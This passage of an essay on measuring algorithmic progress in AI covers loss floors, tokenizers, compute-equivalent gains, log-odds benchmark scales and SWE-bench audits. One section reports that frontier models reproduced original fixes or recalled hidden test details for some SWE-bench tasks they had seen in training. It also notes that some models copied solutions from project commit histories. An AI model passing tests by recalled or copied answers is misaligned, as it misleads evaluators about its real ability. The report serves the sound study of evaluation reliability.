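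Actual estimates of the floor vary much more than this. Videau and colleagues fitted two formulas to 302 of the 404 runs and kept the rest for testing. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gave a floor of 0.45, and their own gave 0.03. On their own runs, the two floors were 1.75 and 1.14. Their formula was generally more accurate, but when the formulas fitted to the 302 runs were tested on seven larger runs, their errors were nearly the same, 2.5% and 2.3%. Videau and colleagues do not conclude from the 0.03 estimate that text has almost no floor. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is the floor.

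Leaving the floor out is worse. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, an open family of language models that differ in size. Without a floor, the exponent on model size was nearly half what it was with one, and the squared error was almost ten times as large. Omitting the floor can also make forecasts much worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested this on the same family, using a test of completing passages of text. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor reduced the average forecast error from 22% to 6% in one version of the family and from 22% to 10% in another.

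The same problem arises when comparing recent models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports losses of 0.638 bits per byte for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base and 0.682 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, with an extrapolated floor of 0.593. The DeepSeek model's loss is 7% higher than Kimi's, but its reducible loss is about twice as high. The paper also uses Kimi's loss as an upper value for the floor, which leaves Kimi with no reducible loss and makes the ratio undefined.

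Growth accounting could avoid the floor by using raw loss, but then the slope on compute keeps changing. In the example, the same multiplication of compute lowers the loss by 0.20 at first and by 0.10 afterwards, so a slope from the two smaller models would be twice too steep for the largest. The logarithm of the reducible loss solves this, because it is a straight line in log compute with slope −γ:

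log(L − floor) = log a − γ log T

The slope is then the same at every level only if the floor is estimated correctly. The compute a recipe needs to reach a given loss does not depend on the floor, so researchers often use the loss curve to measure how much compute one recipe saves over another.

### Different texts and different tokens

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts the text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of their fitted constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning. Suppose that, on the same text, one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token with a tokenizer that averages four bytes per token, and another has a loss of 2.3 with one that averages five. The second model predicts the text better, despite its higher loss per token. Dividing each loss by 0.693 to convert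 nats to bits, and then by the average bytes per token, gives 0.72 bits per byte for the first model and 0.66 for the second. Using bits per byte removes most of the tokenizer's effect, but the result still depends on the text.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. For each kind of text, loss differed from loss on the original kind by a roughly constant amount across models. If that difference is constant, the gap between two models in nats is about the same on every kind of text, but the percentage gap is not. A fall from 2.40 to 2.20 is about 8%, while the same fall on text that is 0.5 nats harder is about 7%. This gives some support for treating loss as an interval scale, and is a reason not to quote percentage changes in it.

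The floor depends on both the training text and the test text, as the formula in *LLMs on the Line* (2025) shows. Better training data may therefore lower the floor. Subtracting the old floor would then make the new model's reducible loss too small, or even negative. The floor also depends on how much context a model can see. Barkeshli and colleagues, using small models that read only short passages, estimated a floor of 3.18 nats per token for educational web pages, compared with Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 1.69.

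### What pretraining loss leaves out

In post-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Reasoning models also use extra compute each time they answer. Pretraining loss reflects none of this, so two products that share one pretrained model have the same loss even if only one of them can solve hard mathematics problems. Using loss as the output index would therefore miss any progress from these later stages, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from reasoning models.

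Using the loss curve also means assuming that developers want the lowest loss for their training budget, and often they do not. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, but according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on roughly 1,900 per parameter. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer may spend extra training compute to improve it. Growth accounts that compare its loss with the lowest available for that compute will record this choice as worse methods.

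Outsiders can measure the loss of an open-weight model, since they can run it on any text. But frontier laboratories rarely publish the loss of their closed models. Even if they did, each would probably report it on its own text with its own tokenizer, so the figures would not be comparable.

### How well loss predicts other results

Loss matters to growth accounting mainly as a proxy for useful ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* tests this proxy by comparing models of several sizes, each trained with one of several methods for stretching a limited supply of text. Their average accuracy on five language tests followed a single curve when plotted against loss, regardless of model size or training method. For harder tests, where accuracy was near chance, the paper measures how well each model predicts the text of the correct answer. These results also fell on one curve,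 but they are weaker evidence because this measure is itself a form of loss.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) offers a cleaner check on whether benchmark accuracy follows loss, since the researchers chose their training recipes by loss alone and ran the benchmarks only at the end. With suitable regularisation, which keeps a model from memorising its training text, accuracy on three science and common-sense tests rose smoothly but with diminishing returns as model size increased, much as loss improved. These models were trained on only 200 million tokens, a tiny amount by current standards.

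The link weakens when post-training comes between the two measurements. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) studied five groups of small models that differed in weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters from growing large. The experiment measured each model's pretraining loss, then tested its reasoning after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). Models with lower loss tended to reason better, but in three of the five groups some models with lower loss reasoned worse than models with higher loss. The weight decay that gave the lowest loss was also not always the best for reasoning. In such cases the models rank differently on loss and reasoning, so no rescaling can turn one measure into the other.

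Even where every model falls on a single curve, that curve converts a fall in loss into a gain in average accuracy only for those five language tests. Other tests would have given a curve of a different shape, so a fall of 0.1 nats could be a large gain on one set of tests and a negligible one on another.

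## Compute-equivalent units: the compute a fixed result would have cost

Compute-equivalent units measure progress by the training compute needed to reach a fixed result, such as a certain loss on a certain text. The efficiency gain, which researchers also call the compute-equivalent gain, is the compute an older method needs to reach that result divided by the compute a newer method needs. If a 2022 recipe needs eight times as much compute as a 2024 recipe, the gain is eightfold, or about 2.8-fold a year, and that yearly factor is the compute-equivalent residual. Because the gain is a ratio of two amounts of compute, rescaling the loss would not change it, and a researcher does not have to decide how much a fall of 0.1 nats is worth.

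### The procedure

1. Choose a test and a level on it, for example 80% accuracy on a set of photographs.
2. Choose a reference method, usually an older one, and tune its settings.
3. Train models with the newer method and record the least compute that reaches the level.
4. Find the compute that the reference method needs for the same level.
5. Divide the reference method's compute by the newer method's. For a yearly rate, spread the gain evenly over the years between the two methods.

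Step 3 is a measurement if the developer discloses the compute, but Step 4 is one only if the reference method reaches the level at a price somebody will pay. Developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so hardly anyone has trained a model with 2012 methods and 2023 amounts of compute. For a modern result, researchers therefore fit a curve to the old method's smaller runs and extend it. They can avoid extrapolating by choosing a result that the old method did reach, but then they learn only how much compute new methods save on a result that few developers still care about.

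### A fixed accuracy on ImageNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown used as their fixed result the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source networks with few changes to their settings and measured the compute each needed to match that accuracy. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, or falling about 1.7-fold a year. Over the same period, Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing hardware, would have cut the cost of compute 11-fold.

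This figure depends on how efficiently the original researchers ran the old method, though it involves no extrapolation. AlexNet trained for 90 passes over the photographs and reached 79.1% accuracy, but it had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes. An answer counts as right here if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped after 62 passes.

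The choice of accuracy level matters far more. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how quickly the required compute halves at five levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only the network's first guess. The last column below is calculated from the formula they fitted to published models, with the training data held at AlexNet's 1.28 million images.

| Accuracy | Halving time | Yearly gain | Compute that 2012 methods would need, as a multiple of AlexNet's |
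|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9-fold | About 1 |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0-fold | About 50 |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5-fold | About 100,000 |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7-fold | Hundreds of millions |
| 88% | 0.67 months | 250,000-fold | No amount is enough |

In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, accuracy is the product of two factors between 0 and 1, one rising with compute and the other with training data. With 2012 methods and AlexNet's photographs, the data factor is about 0.86, so accuracy cannot pass about 86% however much compute the developer adds. Just below such a ceiling, a small improvement in methods saves an enormous amount of compute, which would explain why the halving time is so short at the highest accuracy in the table. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their formula may fail far outside the data, so the large multiples are only indicative, but the finding that methods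 save more compute at higher accuracy is robust. A researcher will therefore find that methods improved modestly if the chosen accuracy level is easy, and that they account for almost all the progress if it is hard.

### A fitted trend for language models

Language models had no result like AlexNet's accuracy that a researcher could reproduce with 15 old networks, so Ho and colleagues used published records in their 2024 study. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, amount of training text and loss on one of three standard text collections. They then used at most three models from any one paper.

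They started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss falls as model size N and training text D grow, and added the passage of time. Each parameter and each token counts for more in later years:

effective N = N × exp(a × years), effective D = D × exp(b × years)

Fitting sets a and b so that the formula predicts the recorded losses. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rates of effective model size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if better methods doubled effective model size every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

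Ho and colleagues' preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7-fold per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and later authors usually round it to threefold. This version has no floor under the loss because the data could not determine one, but they report that adding a floor does not change the doubling time in practice.

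In this design, the losses, sizes and dates are measured, but the compute an old method would have needed to reach a modern loss comes entirely from the curve. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives their best-known figure, a 22,000-fold gain. They call this extrapolation naive and note that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

The preferred version of the trend also assumes that better methods multiply effective compute by the same factor for small and large models, but the data cannot settle whether they do. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents change over time, so that newer methods benefit more from scale, and these predicted held-out models almost as well. The records contain few cases of an old method at large scale or a new method at tiny scale, the cases that would distinguish the versions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress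 in AI* cites a 2025 critique in which Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for the correlation between compute and measured efficiency could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

### Comparing methods in controlled runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues) reports its own training runs of old and new methods. It compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward.

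They first took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured the extra compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every variant reached. Changing the placement of normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, helped most and reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimiser, which updates the parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, differed by less than 5%.

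These gains did not multiply. If the separate savings were independent, reverting four components together should have increased the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but the increase was only a factor of 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains is 21.7-fold, while the measured gain was 7.9-fold. An old component may fit badly into a modern model, which would make the new component it replaces look more valuable than it is. Growth accounts that add up published savings for individual tricks will therefore tend to overstate the residual.

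Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better training data (3-fold), better tokenizers (1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token (2-fold). The product is about 76-fold since 2012, far less than 22,000-fold.

They attribute the gap to some improvements saving more compute in larger runs. They trained both architectures at a range of sizes, subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to each. The transformer's reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 on compute, and the LSTM's with an exponent of 0.067. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. Because the exponents differ, the gain is itself a power of compute, and it nearly doubles for every tenfold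 increase in the LSTM's compute.

To see whether gains from later improvements also depended on scale, they fitted a transformer with the four components reverted to older versions. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. The evidence for scale dependence therefore comes from one change of architecture, and the later components they tested show little of it. A second scale-dependent gain appears in their calculations but not in their experiments. They used the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate how much compute developers wasted by following the older advice of Kaplan and colleagues on model size and training text. At 2023 budgets, the correction is equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

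Extending the curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, 3.7-fold from the better division of compute and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together these make a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, close to the size of the experimental runs, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold.

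The frontier figure is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the curves still passing through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The figure is also uncertain because the LSTM has not had the years of tuning that transformers have. With the recommended LSTM settings for dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, the best loss was 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. A better-tuned reference reduces the estimated gain from every later method.

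Cunningham and colleagues cite this work for rates of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Neither rate appears in the paper's revised version, but both match totals in it if those totals are spread over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. A hundredfold gain, the upper limit for small runs, gives 1.5-fold a year, and a 22,000-fold gain gives 2.5-fold. But the 22,000-fold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who gave it for 2014 to 2023. Their trend of a halving every eight months would give more than 90,000-fold over eleven years. The revised paper gives the gap between its own total and theirs as 6.5-fold, but over equal periods it would be nearer 28-fold. The better citation for the frontier rate is 2.1-fold a year, with a wide margin.

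### When the gain depends on the budget

If the gain varies with compute, the choice of reference method can determine whether any progress is measured. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with the same methods. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because each new model is larger and the LSTM falls further behind at larger sizes. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so its growth rate is zero. The 63% comes from added compute, but growth accounting would count it as an improvement in methods.

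Cunningham and colleagues express the difference with two production functions, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The conventional one is

C = A × T

and their extreme case of algorithms that favour large scale is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. In the second function, better algorithms help only as long as the developer has enough compute to use them. Suppose that algorithms improve from A = 100 to A = 1,000.

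| Capability to reach | Compute needed with A = 100 | Compute needed with A = 1,000 | Gain with min(A, T) × T | Gain with A × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | None | 10-fold |
| 40,000 | 400 | 200 | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 250,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 5-fold | 10-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10-fold | 10-fold |

The compute columns are for the second function. Under the first function, one number describes the improvement at every level. Under the second, algorithms that save a large developer 90% of its compute give a small developer no gain, so any single figure for the gain has to be reported with the budget it applies to.

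The 15% threshold for the feedback loop described earlier assumes that capability responds equally to better algorithms and more compute. This is true for A × T, but in the second function it is true only while A is smaller than T. Once algorithms are ahead of compute, a 1% increase in T raises capability by 2% and a 1% increase in A does nothing. A study of scaling would then find a strong response to compute, even though the loop depends on the response to algorithms, which would be zero. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the two responses are no longer equal when progress depends on scale.

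They call the evidence against C = A × T conclusive, which seems too strong for a general claim about algorithms. The evidence consists of one architectural change measured in small runs and one reallocation of compute calculated from a formula. It is enough to show that the conventional model was wrong for the period that includes the transformer's arrival, and much of the published record covers that period.

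Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why the pattern might not last. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because growing compute made those methods useful. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and might find them.

The training time needed to match GPT-2's loss has fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. That loss is a small-scale result by current standards, yet the yearly rate is well above the 1.5-fold that Cunningham and colleagues list for small runs. They cite no source for the 700-fold figure, so it can only suggest that progress at small scale was faster than the controlled experiments imply. It also measures time, whereas Gundlach and colleagues count arithmetic operations. Their count would not include the gain from a technique such as FlashAttention, which shortens training by making better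 use of a chip's memory without reducing the number of operations.

### Post-training gains

A 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring enhancements made after pretraining in units of pretraining compute. These enhancements included chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps. Ho and colleagues describe an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve benchmark performance by the same amount.

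Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark and a new prompting technique raises its score to 50%. If models trained with one recipe gain five points for every doubling of compute, the technique is equivalent to two doublings, or four times the compute. The two scores are measured, but the five points per doubling come from a fitted curve, so errors in the curve carry over to the estimate. For example, the gain per doubling may change between 40% and 50%.

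Later estimates are larger. Gundlach and colleagues report that Ho and Berg equated the shift from conventional to reasoning models with about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute in 2025. For the whole process of building a model, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, compared with about threefold for pretraining alone. The sixfold rate from the fitted capability score lies between the 3.5-fold and 10-fold estimates and also includes post-training. The component experiments show that gains from separate improvements need not multiply, so dividing 10 by 3 does not reliably give post-training's contribution.

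A unit that counts only training compute ignores the extra compute a reasoning model uses for each answer. If a technique lets a model match one trained with ten times the compute but uses ten times the compute per answer, a developer with many users may save nothing. The training compute used for reinforcement learning is also easy to leave out, but it belongs in the denominator. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders have no curve for estimating what result to expect from a given amount of that compute.

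### Missing numerators and denominators

Gundlach and colleagues leave the gain undefined when the reference method never reaches the result, since it would need infinite compute. In their review of progress in computing, Ho and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with programs that solve large optimisation problems. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made these programs 9 times faster on one class of problem and 50 times faster on another. But 62% of the problems in a recent collection had gone from taking more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds. Including faster hardware, the speed-up on those problems was more than 800-fold, and the exact figure is unknown because the old programs had not finished.

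A lower bound of this kind is still useful because it shows that extra compute could not easily have replaced the method. But a growth account cannot use it as a rate. If a researcher drops such results because they have no ratio, the average covers only results the old method could reach and understates progress.

Training compute figures for models since 2024 are scarce and uncertain. Effective compute is the amount the reference method would have needed to match the new model's result, so a researcher can estimate it without knowing how much compute the new model used. Researchers need the undisclosed figure only to divide growth in effective compute between compute and methods. The gain from methods is effective compute divided by actual compute, so if an outsider's estimate of actual compute is three times too high, the estimated gain is three times too low. Over one year, that error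 is as large as the whole yearly gain in most estimates for pretraining. Over five years, it changes the yearly rate by about a quarter, so long comparisons are much more reliable than short ones when compute is a guess.

In the simulated feedback loop of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Acceleration became self-sustaining in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

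Even a disclosed figure covers only the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final runs and the rest on experiments. Finding a recipe that halves the compute needed for the final run may have taken many times the compute it saves. This does not matter when forecasting what a developer can achieve with a given amount of training compute. But the experiments are part of the total input to the improvement, and leaving them out of an account of that total makes methods look like a source of growth that required no input.

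A researcher also has to choose a measure before fixing a result, and compute calculations can't settle that choice. Instruction fine-tuning gives no gain if the fixed result is pretraining loss, but it may be worth a large multiple of the training compute if the fixed result is the share of user requests that a model carries out correctly.

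## Benchmark records: accuracy, error rate and log-odds

When researchers compare methods at a fixed result, that result is usually a benchmark score. A benchmark record lists the share of questions each model answered correctly, which researchers can express as accuracy, error rate or log-odds. These scales space models differently, so the same record can show progress slowing on one scale but not on another.

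### One record on three scales

In the series below, the odds of a right answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) quadruple every year.

| Year | Odds | Accuracy | Points gained | Error rate | Fall in error rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | | 50% | | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 30 | 20% | 60% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 16 | 94.1% | 14 | 5.9% | 71% | 2.77 |
| 4 | 64 | 98.5% | 4 | 1.5% | 74% | 4.16 |

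Progress has almost stopped when measured by accuracy, but it is speeding up when measured by error rate, because the proportion of remaining errors removed grows each year. Log-odds rise by 1.39 every year.

Gains in accuracy shrink because accuracy has a ceiling, and they would also be small near its floor. An extra 0.1 of log-odds adds 2.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy but about 0.15 at 98.5%.

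This error arises when a researcher measures a slope at one level of an index and applies it at another. Suppose that compute alone would double the odds each year and better methods double them again, so each deserves half the credit. A researcher who measured the effect of compute on models at 50% would find that a year's extra compute adds 16.7 points. Between the second and third years, however, the best model gained only 14.1 points in total. The researcher would credit compute with 118% of the progress and conclude that methods had got worse. In log-odds, compute adds 0.69 a year at every level, so the researcher would correctly credit it with half the progress.

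### Sigmoid fits to compute

Log-odds solve the problem only if each doubling of compute adds the same amount of log-odds at every level of accuracy. This is the same as assuming that accuracy follows a logistic curve, a type of S-shaped curve, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

There is some evidence for this. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Owen (2024) compared ways of predicting benchmark scores from a model's scale and found that a logistic link function was the most accurate. Owen fitted the curves to public models from different developers, which differ in how efficiently they use compute, so the slope has the same weakness as the slope in Merali's regression.

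More recent work uses sigmoids for reinforcement learning, where the output is the share of problems a model solves from a set kept out of its training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits this pass rate as a sigmoid in log compute, with separate parameters for how quickly the rate rises and the level where it flattens. The fits become stable only after the paper discards roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of each run. It is hard to tell from the flat start of a sigmoid when the steep part will begin, and Ho and colleagues cite Owen for the same difficulty in forecasting benchmark scores.

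Ho and colleagues also checked single benchmarks against an outside measure, the task horizon. The log-odds of a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, predicted the logarithm of its task horizon with an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for their combined score. The median R² across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, R² was negative, which means the benchmark predicted horizons worse than the average horizon would have.

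Some of this scatter probably comes from differences in what the benchmarks test. But even on a perfect test of one skill, accuracy may not follow a single logistic curve. If half the questions are school exercises and half are research problems, accuracy will rise to about 50%, stay there until models start solving the research problems, and then rise again. Log-odds would show a pause caused by the choice of questions.

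### Guessing, faulty questions and small tests

A model that knows nothing will still score about 25% by guessing on a test with four options per question. If models know the answers to 5.9%, 20%, 50% and 80% of questions in successive years, the odds of knowing an answer quadruple each year, as before. If they guess on the rest, they score 29.4%, 40%, 62.5% and 85%. The log-odds of these scores rise by 0.47, 0.92 and 1.22, which looks like an acceleration.

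Faulty questions have the opposite effect. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, the best possible score is 95%, and the first series becomes 47.5%, 76%, 89.4% and 93.5%. Log-odds now rise by 1.25, 0.98 and 0.54, so progress appears to slow even though the models improved at the same pace throughout. This happens because faulty questions make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

One formula corrects for both:

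share known = (score − floor) / (cap − floor)

The researcher then takes the log-odds of the share known. The correction for the floor assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. But a model may rule out two of the four options and guess between the others, which gives it a 50% chance. The formula counts some of that partial knowledge as knowing. A model that scores 24% by bad luck gets a negative share known, for which log-odds are undefined.

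The correction for the cap assumes that every model fails every faulty question and that the researcher knows how many questions are faulty. Small errors in the estimated cap matter a great deal, as the table shows for the series whose true cap is 95%.

| Cap the researcher assumes | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 97% | 1.33 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
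| 95% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 94% | 1.42 | 1.53 | 2.34 |

A cap one point too low makes steady progress look like acceleration, and a cap of 93% would make the last score impossible. The researcher could instead estimate the cap from the curve, as the reinforcement learning study does for its upper level. But the estimate would then depend on the curve's assumed shape, as it does for the floor under pretraining loss. The curve may also flatten because the training recipe has reached its limit, and dividing by that limit would remove a real difference between recipes from the accounts.

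Even a faultless test gives imprecise log-odds near the top. With n questions and accuracy p, the standard error is

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

On a 500-question test, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.09 at 50% accuracy and 0.32 at 98%. A model at 98% has made ten mistakes, and five fewer would raise its log-odds by 0.70, which is half a year of progress in the series above. A model with no mistakes has infinite log-odds. To avoid this, statisticians often add half a question to both the right and wrong counts, which would give a perfect score log-odds of 6.9 on 500 questions and 7.6 on 1,000. The value of a perfect score therefore depends on the length of the test.

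### The SWE-bench audits

Faulty questions have distorted two of the most widely used coding benchmarks. Both take problems from the history of real software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changed code passes tests it has not seen.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, which 93 software developers helped to select. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI then examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too strict, for example requiring a function name that the description never mentions. Others had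 tests for features that the description does not ask for.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 struggled with. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the benchmark's error rate, which would put the highest possible score at 90–95%. The gain over those six months depends heavily on which estimate is right.

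| Assumed cap | Log-odds at 74.9% | Log-odds at 80.9% | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.09 | 1.44 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 1.32 | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 2.19 | 0.58 |
| 83.6% | 2.15 | 3.40 | 1.25 |

On the last row, models improved more than three times as fast as the uncorrected scores suggest. But that row assumes that faulty problems cannot be solved, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. All the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some tasks, so they had seen those tasks in training. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes.

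If a model scores 80.9% and 31 of its successes are on the 82 faulty problems, it has solved about 89% of the sound ones (log-odds 2.1). The simple correction would have given 97% (log-odds 3.4). OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

The tests can also be too easy to pass. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR recruited four people who maintain three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed AI-written fixes for 95 of the 500 problems, with the original human fixes as a baseline, and would have rejected many that passed the tests. This fault raises scores, and a correction for the cap would raise them further.

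Changes in how evaluators run the test can also look like progress. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software that lets models read and edit the code, and scores rose significantly. Joining the old and new scores in one record would therefore overstate how much the models improved. Evaluators also run different subsets of the problems. Epoch AI uses 484, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. This seems to matter much less, since leaving out the 16 problems that Epoch AI excludes would have changed one model's score by only 0.1 points.

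OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

By the formula above, the cap should be 72.6% or 65.9%, and the best models have exceeded both. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass explain part of this. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. At least 36 of the 105 successes must therefore have been on tasks with other faults, such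 as overly strict tests or misleading instructions.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the coding benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (their logs of past changes).

A better correction would write the score as a mixture:

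score = (share of sound tasks × pass rate on sound tasks) + (share of faulty tasks × pass rate on faulty tasks)

The simple correction assumes that models pass none of the faulty tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best model passed at least 42% of them (105 of 249), and this pass rate may have risen over time as models learned more of the answers. An accountant who has results for each task can leave out the faulty ones and avoid estimating the pass rate. With only the total score, neither the raw nor the corrected log-odds give a reliable growth rate. The rise of 2.6 in raw log-odds over eight months is large enough that most of it is probably real, but the total score alone isn't enough to determine how much.

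### Tasks with many steps

Fixing a bug takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, then

task success = (step success) ^ (number of steps)

In the next table, models halve their error rate per step each year.

| Year | Success per step | Task of 20 steps | Task of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.2% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
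| 3 | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 78% | 28% |

On the 100-step task, models appear to have no ability for three years and then acquire it quickly. The second-year model would almost certainly score zero on a test of 500 such tasks, although it is far better than the first-year model.

Converting this series to log-odds does not make it a straight line. For the 20-step task, log-odds rise by 2.5, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8, an apparent slowdown, while the negative logarithm of task success changes steadily, halving every year. A logistic link function is therefore wrong for tasks in which every step must succeed, and a researcher who uses it will find a pattern in the growth rate that comes from the number of steps. Real tasks lie somewhere between these cases, since steps are not independent and a model that runs its own tests can find and fix a mistake.

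### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger models seem to acquire suddenly. Wei and colleagues popularised the term in 2022 with many examples of tasks on which models did no better than guessing up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the metric. They tested the GPT-3 family, four models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Performance on longer answers jumped at the largest model when they counted only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also generated more test questions and found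 that even the small models got more answers right than chance would predict.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options. They also created jumps in image models, which had shown none before, by counting a set of images as correct only if the model classified every one correctly.

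They also warn that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few jumps would probably appear by chance. They estimate around a million combinations, though the figures they multiply give closer to 90,000. Their conclusion covers only some published claims, and they do not deny that real jumps could exist.

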